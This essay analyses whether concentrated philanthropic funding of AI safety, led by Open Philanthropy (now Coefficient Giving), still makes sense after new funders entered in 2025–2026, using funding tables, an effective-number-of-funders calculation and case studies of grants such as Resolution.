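# Does the case for concentrated AI safety funding survive new money?

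## The argument for concentrated funding and the field it was made for

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether through accident, misuse or a loss of human control. Technical researchers test what new models can do, study how they reach their answers, and try to train them to pursue the goals their designers intended. Others work on policy, such as what companies should have to disclose. AI companies pay their own safety staff, and a few governments run testing institutes. Much of the remaining work happens in nonprofits, universities and training programmes that depend on grants. For about a decade, one organisation, Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), decided where most of the philanthropic money went.

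Defenders of concentrated funding thought it suited a young field with few experts. Since 2024, governments, new foundations, and people who grew rich through AI companies have added or promised money. If one expert funder was right for a small field, whether it is still right alongside other funders depends on what the original argument relied on and who was making the decisions.

### Donors, advisers and grantmakers

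A donor is the person or foundation whose money is given. An adviser recommends how a donor should give. A grantmaker is a person, usually on an adviser's staff, who finds and investigates possible grants and recommends some of them.

The donors here are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and of the software company Asana, and his wife Cari Tuna, a former journalist. According to the encyclopaedia entry *Open Philanthropy*, the couple started their foundation, Good Ventures, in 2011. The foundation partnered with GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded, and the two named their joint work the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014.

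At first, the donor took part in the adviser's decisions. Karnofsky, in *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017*, counted a grant as "recommended" once an investigator had proposed it and he and Tuna had both approved it. Donor and adviser have since become somewhat more separate. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) describes outstanding opportunities that Good Ventures chooses not to pursue, and mentions some conservative policy groups as a likely example. So "concentrated funding" can mean that the money comes from one rich couple, or that several donors follow one team of advisers. A new donor who simply takes that team's advice adds money but doesn't add another decision-maker.

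### The field's money up to 2024

AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) put AI safety spending in 2014 at $1.75 million, almost all of it at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. Spending reached about $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016, by which time more than 50 organisations had an explicit AI safety programme. Later overviews repeat a figure of about $9 million for 2017, but this is uncertain because the 2017 study gives only a forecast for that year, of $10.5 million, and calls it a very loose guess.

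Open Philanthropy did not yet dominate this field. Most of the money for academic technical research came through the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit whose grant programme Elon Musk had mostly funded. But Musk had by then turned his attention to OpenAI, and Karnofsky wrote in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that he knew of no other private funder of similar size. Funding became concentrated at least partly because no one else with that much money was funding the field. *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021) notes that by about 2019 there was still no new donor on the scale of Good Ventures.

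The usual figure for AI safety funding in 2019 is $40 million, which comes from *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021) by the careers charity 80,000 Hours. That was about a tenth of all the money given within effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. 80,000 Hours built the estimate mainly by averaging Open Philanthropy's grants over three years, and told readers to treat it as extremely rough. The estimate leaves out donors who do not identify with the movement, so it cannot be used to calculate Open Philanthropy's share of the whole field. Within the movement, there was little money from anyone else. On the same rough guess, all other donors together gave $30 million a year to every long-term cause and movement building combined.

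By 2022 Open Philanthropy was clearly the largest funder of AI safety. The funders' own grant databases show that it gave about $73 million that year, against about $7 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes the money of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The FTX Future Fund, a large newcomer, made about $32 million in grants before its parent company went bankrupt in November. Even the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals, got some 40 percent of its money from Open Philanthropy. In the related field of effective altruism movement building, MacAskill (2023), in *Decision making and decentralisation in EA*, put Open Philanthropy's share of funding at around 70 percent.

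The total for 2024 is less certain. Coefficient Giving estimates that philanthropy against climate change in 2023, which was $9 billion to $15 billion, was about twenty times as large as philanthropy for AI safety and security in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety and security, which is hard to reconcile with the 2022 figures unless the new category includes much more than the earlier counts did. None of these totals is very reliable, but they leave little doubt about which funder was largest from 2019 onwards.

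### The five premises

One has to piece the defence of this concentration together from essays that Open Philanthropy published in 2016 and from later exchanges between grantmakers and applicants. Set out as an argument, it has five premises:

1. People able to judge AI safety work are scarce.
2. One decision-maker avoids double funding (two funders unknowingly paying for the same need) and avoids gaps that several funders would each leave to the others.
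3. One strategy can build organisations that fit together.
4. One funder can decline a harmful project and make the refusal stick.
5. A large budget, in the hands of people whom the donor trusts, allows fast and large bets.

The conclusion is that one funder should decide most of the field's grants. Each premise could be true without the others, and some support the conclusion much less directly than they seem to.

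Open Philanthropy complained from the start that too few people could judge grants. Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that senior staff time was scarcer than money, and he doubted that a generalist could judge grants alone. Open Philanthropy had joined the Future of Life Institute's 2015 call for proposals because a panel of experts would choose the winners. It would have stayed out if the choice had been left to its own nontechnical staff.

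Applicants ran into the same shortage. *EA is vetting-constrained* (2019) describes a startup that a grantmaking organisation interviewed and rejected. The organisation explained that it lacked the expertise to evaluate such projects and therefore relied on references. An Open Philanthropy grantmaker replied that vetting was only part of the problem. The easy grants had already been made, the grantmaker said, and the next ones needed someone to find an inexperienced team, advise it, or argue with it about its aims. The manager of a fund for movement-building projects disagreed, at least in that area, saying the fund had time to spare and too few good applications.

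The complaint that good grantmakers are scarce has persisted as the field has grown. Muehlhauser (2026), who runs AI policy grantmaking at Coefficient Giving, repeats it on the organization's behalf in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. But scarcity alone shows only that good grantmakers should direct a lot of money. The case for a single funder also requires that they judge better as one team, perhaps because they can pool what they know. Muehlhauser claims something like this for his colleagues, who have watched hundreds of grants play out since 2015 and see private information about grantees.

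In his 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy on "hits-based giving", which means betting on rare but very large successes, Karnofsky advised grantmakers to hesitate before funding anything that looked like a fit for another funder. If the other funder would have paid anyway, the grant only makes the money arrive slightly sooner. If the other funder considered the project and declined, there may have been a good reason.

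Funding gaps arise when each funder waits for another to decide. *EA is vetting-constrained* describes a startup that approached at least four grantmaking organisations, three of which deferred to the fourth. The fourth promised an answer in November, then in December, then after the holidays, and at one point admitted that it lacked the capacity to review the application properly. A single funder would have had nobody to defer to. But the fourth organisation's problem was too few staff, which a single funder could also have, so the example supports concentrated funding less than it seems to.

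Funders are also slow to learn about each other's grants. When a reader asked in 2026 why organisations that Coefficient Giving thought well of still seemed short of money, Muehlhauser answered that sometimes a very large grant had just been made and the news had not yet spread. A second funder who hadn't heard about the grant could easily pay for the same thing. In his essay on hits-based giving, Karnofsky proposed understanding the other funders and keeping on good terms with them, a more modest remedy than replacing them.

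A funder that only chooses among applications lets the applicants shape the field, and in 2015 they were proposing little. Berger and Oehlsen, in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* (2025), recall that there were few obvious things to do, so Open Philanthropy paid for academic research, new policy institutions and the training of experts. Active grantmaking, as Muehlhauser describes it, goes further: the grantmaker identifies a gap, recruits a founder and helps get the new organisation running, which takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications.

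A funder who looks at the whole field can try to support organisations that complement each other. Coefficient Giving's listed grantees include BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, the MATS programme, which pairs early-career researchers with mentors, and Redwood Research, which works on keeping AI systems under control even when they try to subvert the safeguards. A newcomer could in principle go through the first two and end up at the third. Nobody knows whether separate funders would have produced the same path.

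One worry is that a single strategy will lead to a single set of ideas. Berger and Oehlsen reply that they deliberately funded people who disagreed with one another and with Open Philanthropy, and that they gave the top prize in an essay contest to a paper that strongly challenged their thinking. This is a fair answer about the range of opinions, but the same few people still chose which disagreements to fund.

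**Keeping harmful projects unfunded** Karnofsky thought people could easily do harm in this field while trying to do good. Publicity about AI risk could feed exaggerated reporting, rush governments into bad regulation and turn AI researchers against the subject. Research done without input from leading scientists could make them take safety work less seriously.

Harm of this sort falls on everyone in the field, so one funder's refusal achieves nothing if another funder says yes. This is known as the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several actors can go ahead alone, the most optimistic of them decides, so harmful projects become more likely to find a backer as the number of independent funders grows. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains that this can happen even when all the actors mean well, as long as they are unsure whether the results will be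 good or bad. A contributor to the discussion of *Issues with centralised grantmaking* took this as a reason not to dismiss centralised funding too early, but added that the danger varies with the type of project and that funders who talk to each other might avoid much of it.

The 2019 debate showed how much trust the premise requires. The Open Philanthropy grantmaker suspected that lowering the bar would be bad for the world, but admitted to being neither willing nor easily able to explain why. Another reader then asked whether it was bad that other funders existed, presumably with lower bars, and sometimes funded what Open Philanthropy had passed over. Anyone who answers yes is asking the field to accept a veto from a funder that cannot fully explain its reasons.

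Karnofsky's essay on hits-based giving is the fullest source on the case for fast, large bets. He reasoned that a $1 million grant certain to prevent 500 deaths has the same expected value as one with a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000. If a few enormous successes account for most of the good philanthropy does, a funder should be willing to back projects that are more than 90 percent likely to fail. He cited the contraceptive pill. According to one historian, Katharine McCormick alone paid for crucial early research on it.

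Large groups seldom make such bets. Karnofsky thought a compromise among many people would probably be defensible but was unlikely to be extraordinary. He therefore wanted as few people as possible to set strategy, and hoped eventually to leave each cause largely to the staff member who knew it best. He also wanted staff to be free to make decisions before explaining them, which requires a donor who trusts them.

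This argument concerns how a funder works internally, however. In the wider world, Karnofsky said he would rather see individuals pursue ideas that excite them, with the better ideas gaining ground as they prove successful, than see everyone agree beforehand. Applied to philanthropy, that preference seems to favour several funders, each with very few people in charge. The advantage of a single dominant funder is its size, which lets it carry an unpopular idea further than anyone else could.

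### The admitted costs

Nobody claimed that the arrangement was free.

- Grantees come to depend on one source and grow wary of offending it; *EA is vetting-constrained* first appeared without a name because its writer feared for projects that might need the grantmakers' money.
- The funder has blind spots, as Karnofsky conceded in 2016 when he worried about an "echo chamber", and as Coefficient Giving conceded again in 2025 when it invited other funders to correct them.
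- And there is a single point of failure, since a funder that loses its money or changes its mind leaves most of the field with nowhere else to apply.

MacAskill recognised the benefits of tight coordination and clear decision-making, and on balance still leaned towards less centralisation.

New money could change the facts that determine whether the five premises outweigh these costs, but it would have to change a different fact for each premise.

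| Premise | Fact about the world it relies on | What new money would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| Judges are scarce | Few people can tell good AI safety work from bad, and they judge better as one team | New funders would have to bring or train capable grantmakers of their own |
| One decision-maker avoids double funding and gaps | Separate funders do not know in time what the others are paying for or turning down | Funders would have to share plans and decisions early enough to act on them |
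| One strategy builds organisations that fit together | Important organisations will not appear unless someone with a view of the whole field sets out to create them | Several funders would have to do active grantmaking, and their creations would have to fit without a common plan |
| One funder's refusal sticks | A project that the main funder rejects cannot find the money elsewhere | One independent funder willing to say yes is enough; the danger of harmful projects remains |
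| A large trusted budget allows fast, large bets | Only one funder has both the sums and the freedom to decide quickly | Another funder would need comparable sums and a donor equally willing to let staff decide |

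## The money added since 2024 and what it does to concentration

New money can change the facts behind the five premises only if there is enough of it and it comes from new sources. The amounts below are what philanthropists gave in 2025 and budgeted for 2026. They exclude fortunes that people have promised to give away later. The most complete list is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a platform where donors fund projects publicly. Manifund compiles it from announcements, grant databases and private messages, and the 1 November 2026 edition covers thirteen funders.

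| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) | Where the 2026 figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1,000M | A staff member's forecast |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Manifund's estimate; no list of grants yet |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | A target on a hiring page, since removed |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | An upper limit for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | not known | $100M | A target for money "mobilized" |
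| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | The main 2026 round, now decided |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | The organisers' forecast for their first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15M | $40M | Private communications |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Manifund's estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | about $0 | $11M | Ten months of grants, extended to a year |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | not known | $10M | A pledge of €50M, spread over several years |
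| Manifund | $6M | $8M | Ten months of grants, extended to a year |
| Transformative AI Fund (formerly the Long-Term Future Fund) | $1.2M | $4M | Money left when the old fund closed |
| **Total** | **$566M** | **$1,852M** | |

On these figures, philanthropy for AI safety more than tripled in a year. Manifund acknowledges that some dollars appear twice, because one funder's grant can become part of another's budget. For instance, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund made $2.77 million of its 2026 grants through Manifund, whose total by November was $7.05 million.

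The total also depends on what counts as AI safety. The table excludes government budgets and foundations concerned with AI's broader place in society. The McGovern Foundation (2025) announced $75.8 million in grants for "public purpose" AI, in areas such as climate resilience, human rights and journalism. Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500M to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* describes a much larger joint pledge by several foundations. Including such money would make the field look less concentrated. The McGovern grants alone would lower Coefficient Giving's share of the 2025 total from 72 percent to 64 percent. But an organisation that tests whether AI models deceive their evaluators probably couldn't get money from a fund for climate resilience or journalism, so the narrower count better reflects the funding choices that safety organisations have.

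### Why Coefficient Giving has two sets of figures

Coefficient Giving's own totals differ from Manifund's. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025.

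Manifund reached its figure of $409 million for 2025 by adding up two public lists of Coefficient Giving's grants. The lists show $324.3 million from a fund devoted to AI and $85.0 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks in general. Some of the $85.0 million may be unrelated to AI.

Coefficient Giving's own category seems narrower than the AI list, since it does not mention policy, yet its total is higher, at $351 million compared with $324.3 million. This is most likely because the public lists are incomplete. They are certainly incomplete for 2026. By mid-October they showed $287 million, less than Coefficient Giving says it committed in August. They lacked a grant of more than $70 million to Redwood Research and Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. Measuring concentration from the public lists alone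 would badly understate it.

Both counts record money when it is committed, which is before grantees spend it. The Redwood grant covers two years, and a $68 million grant to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, covers three. So a billion dollars committed in 2026 does not mean grantees will spend a billion that year.

The table's $1 billion figure comes from *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. Writing in May, Muehlhauser expected Good Ventures to grant about that much in 2026 for all AI work, including policy. By September, Coefficient Giving expected to pass $1 billion without counting policy. The figure is therefore probably too low, which matters because it's by far the largest entry.

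Coefficient Giving managed this growth partly by shortening its investigations and by requiring active approval for a typical grant from only one person besides the investigator. It approved $10 million for a mathematicians' institute 12 days after the first conversation. Its leaders are hurrying mainly because they think transformative AI may arrive within a few years. Another reason is that they expect a wave of new donors and want organisations to grow now, so that those organisations can use the later money well. Coefficient Giving argues that money today is worth more to organisations than money in two years, because they need time to hire and plan.

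### The other large funders

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is the largest new funder, and its contribution is the hardest to count. In June 2026 it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which includes biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people as well as model safety. By November it had not published a list of those grants. Manifund estimates the foundation's resilience funding for the year at $250 million, but also cites a late September press report that it had paid out nearly $200 million across all its programmes, including medicine. The foundation would have to spend much faster to reach $250 million for resilience alone, unless the estimate includes grants it has approved but not yet paid.

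Longview Philanthropy, which the barrister Natalie Cargill founded in 2018, mostly advises wealthy donors by designing giving strategies and recommending grants. It also runs funds whose grants are chosen by its own staff. Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund* reports that the main fund for AI raised $20 million and paid $11.1 million to 18 organisations between December 2024 and September 2025. Most of the rest of Longview's money moves through donors who may accept or refuse its advice. Longview has few AI staff. *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* lists six AI grantmakers there at the start of 2026, and by November its AI programme listed ten people.

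Longview's figures for 2025 vary, partly because some of them cover all its causes. A staff member put the total at more than $60 million, and a later job advertisement put it at more than $75 million. The $200 million in the table for 2026 was a target. Longview may exceed it, since doubling the growth in its website's running total over the first half of 2026 gives about $350 million. But that estimate assumes the second half will resemble the first, and a few large gifts could easily make it wrong.

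Four people founded Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit formerly called Polaris Ventures, in 2019. Its AI work focuses on misuse, cooperation between advanced AI systems, and the welfare of AI systems. It makes grants of $100,000 to $15 million, finds most of them through its own research, and does not answer most proposals. Because it also funds animal welfare and work on democracy, the AI safety part of its "up to" $100 million is presumably smaller than the table suggests.

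Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, pays mainly for academic research. Its $10 million for AI safety in 2025 went to 27 projects. Most of its AI money goes to other things, including work that speeds up AI progress. In 2026 it held three competitions for safety research, on trustworthy AI, interpretability and systems of many AI agents, but had announced no winners by November. The head of its safety programme left in July for the OpenAI Foundation.

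The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund is nearly a one-person operation. JueYan Zhang, a former portfolio manager at the investment firm BlackRock, started it in 2023 to pool several donors' money and fill urgent gaps quickly. It has made more than 150 grants with about one full-time employee. It is unclear how much the fund gives. Manifund's table lists $40 million for 2026, based on private communications, while Trace, Manifund's own database of grants, lists $25 million. Trace itemises only 9 percent of the fund's giving and estimates the rest. Manifund calls its totals for non-reporting funders best guesses.

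The 2026 figure for the Astralis Foundation may describe money raised rather than grants made. Astralis, which pools money from more than a dozen donors for work mainly in Europe and Asia, planned to "mobilize" about $100 million in 2026, but the same announcement gives $100 million in grants as a goal for 2027. Astralis had also already deployed more than $30 million in its first 18 months, presumably some of it in 2025, but the table leaves its 2025 entry blank, so that year's total omits any such spending.

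### The effective number of funders

The table has eight funders with significant giving in 2025 and thirteen in 2026. That comparison is not very informative, since a fund with $4 million does little to balance one with $1 billion. The effective number of funders corrects for size. It is

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …),

where each s is one funder's share of the total. With two equal funders the shares are one half each, their squares add up to one half, and N is 2. If one of the two gives 90 percent, the squares add up to 0.82 and N is only 1.2. Squaring makes the large shares count for more. Economists use the same sum of squares, under the name of the Herfindahl index, to measure how concentrated a market is.

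In 2025, Coefficient Giving's share was 409/566, or 0.722, which squares to 0.522. Longview's share was 0.106, which squares to 0.011. The squared shares of the other six funders add 0.008. The total is 0.541, and N, its inverse, is 1.85.

In 2026, Coefficient Giving's share falls to 0.540, which is 0.292 when squared. The OpenAI Foundation's squared share adds 0.018, Longview's adds 0.012, and Macroscopic's and Astralis's add 0.003 each. The remaining eight funders together add about 0.002. The sum is 0.330, so N is 3.03. Giving to AI safety in 2026 is therefore about as concentrated as if three equal-sized funders gave all of it.

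The new money spread out the field's funding, but by much less than the growth in the total might suggest. The total grew 3.3-fold and the effective number only 1.6-fold, because Coefficient Giving also grew. It added $591 million, while all other funders together added $695 million. Coefficient Giving's total rose 2.4-fold and the others' combined total rose 5.4-fold, from a much lower base. If Coefficient Giving had stayed at $409 million while the others grew as they did, its share would have dropped to 32 percent and the effective number would have reached 5.3.

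The many small new funders hardly change N. A funder with 54 percent of the money contributes 0.292 to the sum of squared shares by itself, so N cannot rise above 3.4 no matter how many funders split the other 46 percent. N could change much further only if a very large funder entered or Coefficient Giving shrank.

Because so many of the entries are weak, it is worth changing a few of them to see what happens.

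| Change to the 2026 figures | Coefficient Giving's share | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 3.0 |
| Longview moves $350M, not $200M | 50% | 3.3 |
| OpenAI Foundation gives $130M, not $250M | 58% | 2.8 |
| Coefficient Giving commits $1.2 billion, not $1 billion | 58% | 2.7 |
| OpenAI Foundation gives $130M, Astralis $60M and the Tactical Opportunities Fund $25M | 60% | 2.6 |

The starting point is uncertain too. If $20 million of Astralis's early giving fell in 2025, the effective number for that year was 2.0. Every version still shows a real rise between the two years, and Coefficient Giving has at least about half the money in each.

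### Deciding bodies, fortunes and grantees

These calculations treat each row of the table as one funder. That is roughly right for arguments about the scarcity of judges or the power to refuse a harmful project, which depend on who makes the decisions. Someone who worries that the field relies on one couple's wealth should instead group the money by the fortune it comes from.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's row grows from $35 million to $64 million, but the whole increase came from Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune also funds Coefficient Giving. In 2025 Jaan Tallinn was the only donor, and *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) put the recommended total at $34.33 million. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) assigns about $29 million of that to AI. Moskovitz joined as a second donor in 2026. Manifund gives the split for that year's main round as $34.10 million from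 Tallinn and $29.03 million from Moskovitz, so Tallinn's contribution did not grow.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's list of grants shows the same thing for individual organisations. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for signs of scheming, received $9,000 from Tallinn and $306,000 from Moskovitz. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs an online forum for the field, received about $3 million from Moskovitz and $671,000 from Tallinn, most of which was a pledge to match other donations. But the fund's evaluators examined these applications, rather than Coefficient Giving's staff. This helps with worries about Coefficient Giving's blind spots, but not with worries about Moskovitz's finances.

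Two other rows include some of the same fortune. Moskovitz planned to put about $5 million into the first round of joint funding through Lightcone Commons, to which Tallinn offered $10 million. BlueDot Impact, which gives small grants to individuals and new projects, has raised $71 million, including $25.6 million from a single Coefficient Giving grant. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving also transferred its career-change grant programme to BlueDot, along with money to support it. BlueDot now makes grant decisions that Coefficient Giving used to make, partly with Coefficient Giving's money.

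Counting Moskovitz's share of the Survival and Flourishing Fund and his planned $5 million for Lightcone Commons with Coefficient Giving, and combining Tallinn's money in the same way, lowers the effective number for 2026 from 3.0 to 2.9. The fortune of Moskovitz and Tuna then accounts for 56 percent of the total and nearly half of the growth since 2025. The change is small because $34 million is small beside $1 billion. Splitting Longview and Astralis into their many separate donors would raise the number again, to 3.0 at most. Whether we count by fortune or by deciding body therefore makes little difference to measured concentration across the field, though it greatly affects how one reads the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

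Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences also both gave to the AI Safety Fund, a pool of more than $10 million that four AI companies and several philanthropies created in late 2023. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports more than $5 million for 11 projects and limits the remaining money to narrow, urgent research. The pool is too small to change the figures, and Manifund leaves it out of the table.

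Advice can also concentrate decisions in a way the table doesn't show. Coefficient Giving expects to direct money from dozens of donors besides Good Ventures, some of whom, according to Muehlhauser, have billions to give. The $1 billion in the table excludes their money. If they gave $200 million on Coefficient Giving's recommendation, and none of it was already counted in another row, Coefficient Giving would direct 58 percent of the total and the effective number would be 2.7. At the end of October 2026, Coefficient Giving appointed a managing director to expand this advisory work.

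An organisation that fears offending its main funder cares about how much of its own budget would vanish if that funder left. One could therefore identify each organisation's largest funder and count only those funders. Suppose that ten organisations of equal size each receive 55 percent of their income from the same funder and 5 percent from each of nine others. Measured by share of money, the effective number of funders is 3.1, about the same as the real figure for 2026. But all ten organisations have the same largest funder, so the count by largest funder is one. If the nine smaller funders had instead used the same money to fully fund a few organisations, each funder's share of the total would be unchanged, but those organisations would receive nothing from the dominant funder.

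Nobody can yet calculate this for the whole field, because that would require complete accounts from hundreds of organisations. Individual cases suggest that the large grantees look more like the ten organisations that share a funder. Epoch AI gets philanthropic money from at least three sources, including Coefficient Giving, Tallinn and Moskovitz, but the amounts are very unequal. Coefficient Giving's grant is worth about $23 million a year, while the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round brought in $646,000, of which $542,000 came from Moskovitz. Resolution's $160 million is more than the 2026 budget of any funder in the table except the OpenAI Foundation, Longview and Coefficient Giving.

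Small funders can matter a great deal at an earlier stage. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) describes Timaeus, a research group that started in August 2023 with $143,000 from four people who had their own budgets from Manifund. Timaeus later merged with Resolution. Manifund's regrantors funded the group first, at perhaps a thousandth of the price, but Coefficient Giving now supplies the money for the merged organisation to grow. One fortune does not dominate everywhere, either. PauseAI Global, which campaigns for a halt to developing the most advanced AI, received $1,017,000 from Tallinn in the 2026 round and $480,000 from Moskovitz.

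Some funders are trying to reduce this dependence. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund began to offer part of its money as matching pledges, which an organisation receives only if it finds other donors. Organisations that chose this got a boost in the evaluation, and pledges made up $9.7 million of the $34.33 million recommended that year. Other donors can be hard to find. Muehlhauser acknowledged that some good organisations had gaps in their budgets because they were trying to diversify their funding and money from outside Coefficient Giving was scarcer than money from within it.

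## The view that more money makes expert grantmakers more valuable

People at Coefficient Giving think the new money strengthens the case for expert grantmakers. Muehlhauser made this argument in May 2026 in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, which was also a recruitment notice. He wrote that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years, some of it as investments. Most of that money depends on a very small number of people who can vet or create opportunities. A new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would likely move more than $30 million in the first year, and might move more than $100 million. When a strong candidate turns the job down, there is often no slightly weaker one to hire, and the money usually goes unspent for another year.

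In *Philanthropy inflection point*, an interview with Stanford PACS, a Stanford University centre on philanthropy, Cari Tuna says she and Moskovitz always meant the organisation's research and recommendations to be shared infrastructure for other donors in their position. On this view, a newcomer with a billion dollars has little reason to spend years building a second research staff from the same few candidates. The existing staff can advise both donors, and each hour of their work becomes more valuable as more donors join.

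### Why judgement gets scarcer when money arrives

A donor can double a field's funding much faster than the field can find twice as many people who know it well enough to spend the money. Suppose a funder has $50 million a year and ten grantmakers, each of whom can investigate $5 million of grants. They can spend the whole budget, so an eleventh grantmaker would only improve their choices a little. If the budget rises to $100 million, the ten can still investigate only $50 million of grants, and the rest goes unspent that year. An eleventh grantmaker would now let the funder spend another $5 million.

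The shortage can also shift from grantmakers to money. *Alignment grantmaking is funding-limited right now*, written in 2023, describes how grantmakers went within a month or two from having money left over to having more good applicants than they could fund. The evidence was mostly word of mouth, but it fits the arithmetic, since more grantmakers don't help much when money is short.

Muehlhauser's $30 million should be discounted, though, because by his own account the money that a missing grantmaker would have moved is delayed rather than lost. If a year's delay reduces a grant's value by a fifth, someone who moves $30 million on time adds about as much as $6 million of extra grants would. The discount is smaller if the queue keeps growing, since money at the back may wait many years. It nearly disappears for anyone who expects transformative AI before the delayed money could be spent well.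 A grantmaker's estimated value therefore depends heavily on when one expects transformative AI, which Coefficient Giving's staff think may come soon.

The ten grantmakers in the example could also double every grant, which is easier than hiring. They need more colleagues only if their existing grantees can't use the extra money well.

### Active grantmaking and the claim of coherence

Muehlhauser argues that important organisations don't exist yet. His examples include a credible scorecard for AI companies, more specialised outside auditors, and projects to develop better ways of monitoring a model's written reasoning. His team has not received good applications for these, so it has moved towards active grantmaking and closed a call for proposals to free staff for that work.

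The claim that one strategy produces organisations that fit together rests mostly on this kind of work. An applicant knows one project well but may not know what the rest of the field lacks. A grantmaker who has read hundreds of proposals can notice that nobody is grading the companies, look for a founder, and give the new organisation enough money to matter from the start. The same grantmaker can see that a scorecard would be more accurate if independent auditors supplied some of the findings, and start creating those too. Two funders who commissioned organisations without talking to each other might both create scorecards and leave out the auditors.

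Muehlhauser concedes in a footnote that founders are scarce too, but he argues that grantmakers can find more of them by spending more time searching, including outside their own networks. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders that opened in September 2026, does this with talent scouts, a bounty for successful referrals, and pitch days. Its organisers describe top talent as the bottleneck, which is compatible with a shortage of grantmakers if part of a grantmaker's job is finding founders.

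The headhunter may not have to work for the largest funder. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, pays outsiders for project proposals, then helps find people to lead the projects and donors to pay for them. Catalyze Impact, an incubator, presents a group of young organisations, including Luthien, which is trying to make AI control methods ready for practical use, and Anchor Research, which tests whether AI systems stay safe over days or weeks of work. Organisations like the Institute and Catalyze can do the strategic part of active grantmaking without holding the money. But they can't promise a founder $20 million, and a good candidate with a secure job may want that promise before resigning.

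Commenting on Muehlhauser's post, Buhl, who had done some incubation work, doubted that the method is as efficient as it looks. Buhl thought founding one organisation yourself usually does more good than getting others to found a couple, because a vision is hard to pass on and the people who could carry it out are often already doing something equally useful. If Buhl is right, some of the best potential grantmakers should found organisations instead.

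Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, goes further. He told Chen, in *[Podcast] Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, that he doesn't believe grantmaking benefits from specialisation at all, because full-time grantmakers lose direct experience of the work. In his view, Coefficient Giving stayed on course in the past because many of its staff also did research and published their ideas, which he says they no longer do. The published transcript is AI-edited, so his exact words are uncertain, and he was planning a rival funding platform at the time. His objection still applies directly to active grantmaking, where grantmakers decide what gets built based on their own picture of the field.

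### Four grants and what smaller funders could have done

In September 2026 Coefficient Giving presented four recent grants as examples of its new speed and ambition. Because Coefficient Giving chose the examples, they should show the advantages of a dominant funder about as well as any grants can.

**Resolution, $160 million.** Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, leads Resolution. It brings together researchers from the institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, and aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. The researchers want principled reasons to expect that a model that behaves well in tests will also do so outside them, and they plan to automate much of the research.

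The founders make the coherence argument. They expect partial success in one line of research to fill gaps in another, which happens more often when people share a building than when separate organisations exchange findings every six months. One organisation can also spread the cost of the security that AI companies may demand before sharing their newest models. The founders also expected one large organisation to raise money more easily than several small ones, which suggests that large funders may encourage large grantees.

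Resolution's founders at first planned to raise $100 million to $150 million. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that $108 million is firm and that the other $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing power the work needs. Coefficient Giving is the only initial funder, and the process took six weeks from the first conversation. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) dates Resolution's founding to June and the announcement of the grant to the week of 10 July. The first conversation must therefore have happened by about the end of May, early enough for Coefficient Giving's staff to have influenced the plan. But the founders already knew from working together that they wanted to join forces.

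Apart from Coefficient Giving, only the OpenAI Foundation and Longview expected to give more than $160 million in all of 2026. A group of smaller funders could have put together the $108 million in stages, but Irving's team would have had to persuade each of them, and any of them might have waited for the others. Smaller funders would more likely have kept supporting separate teams, as they had with Timaeus. That would have been worse only if the research goes better in a single organisation, which nobody yet knows. A single large organisation also has drawbacks. Resolution acknowledges that it may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers who could found other organisations, and that it doesn't plan to train people who still need much mentoring.

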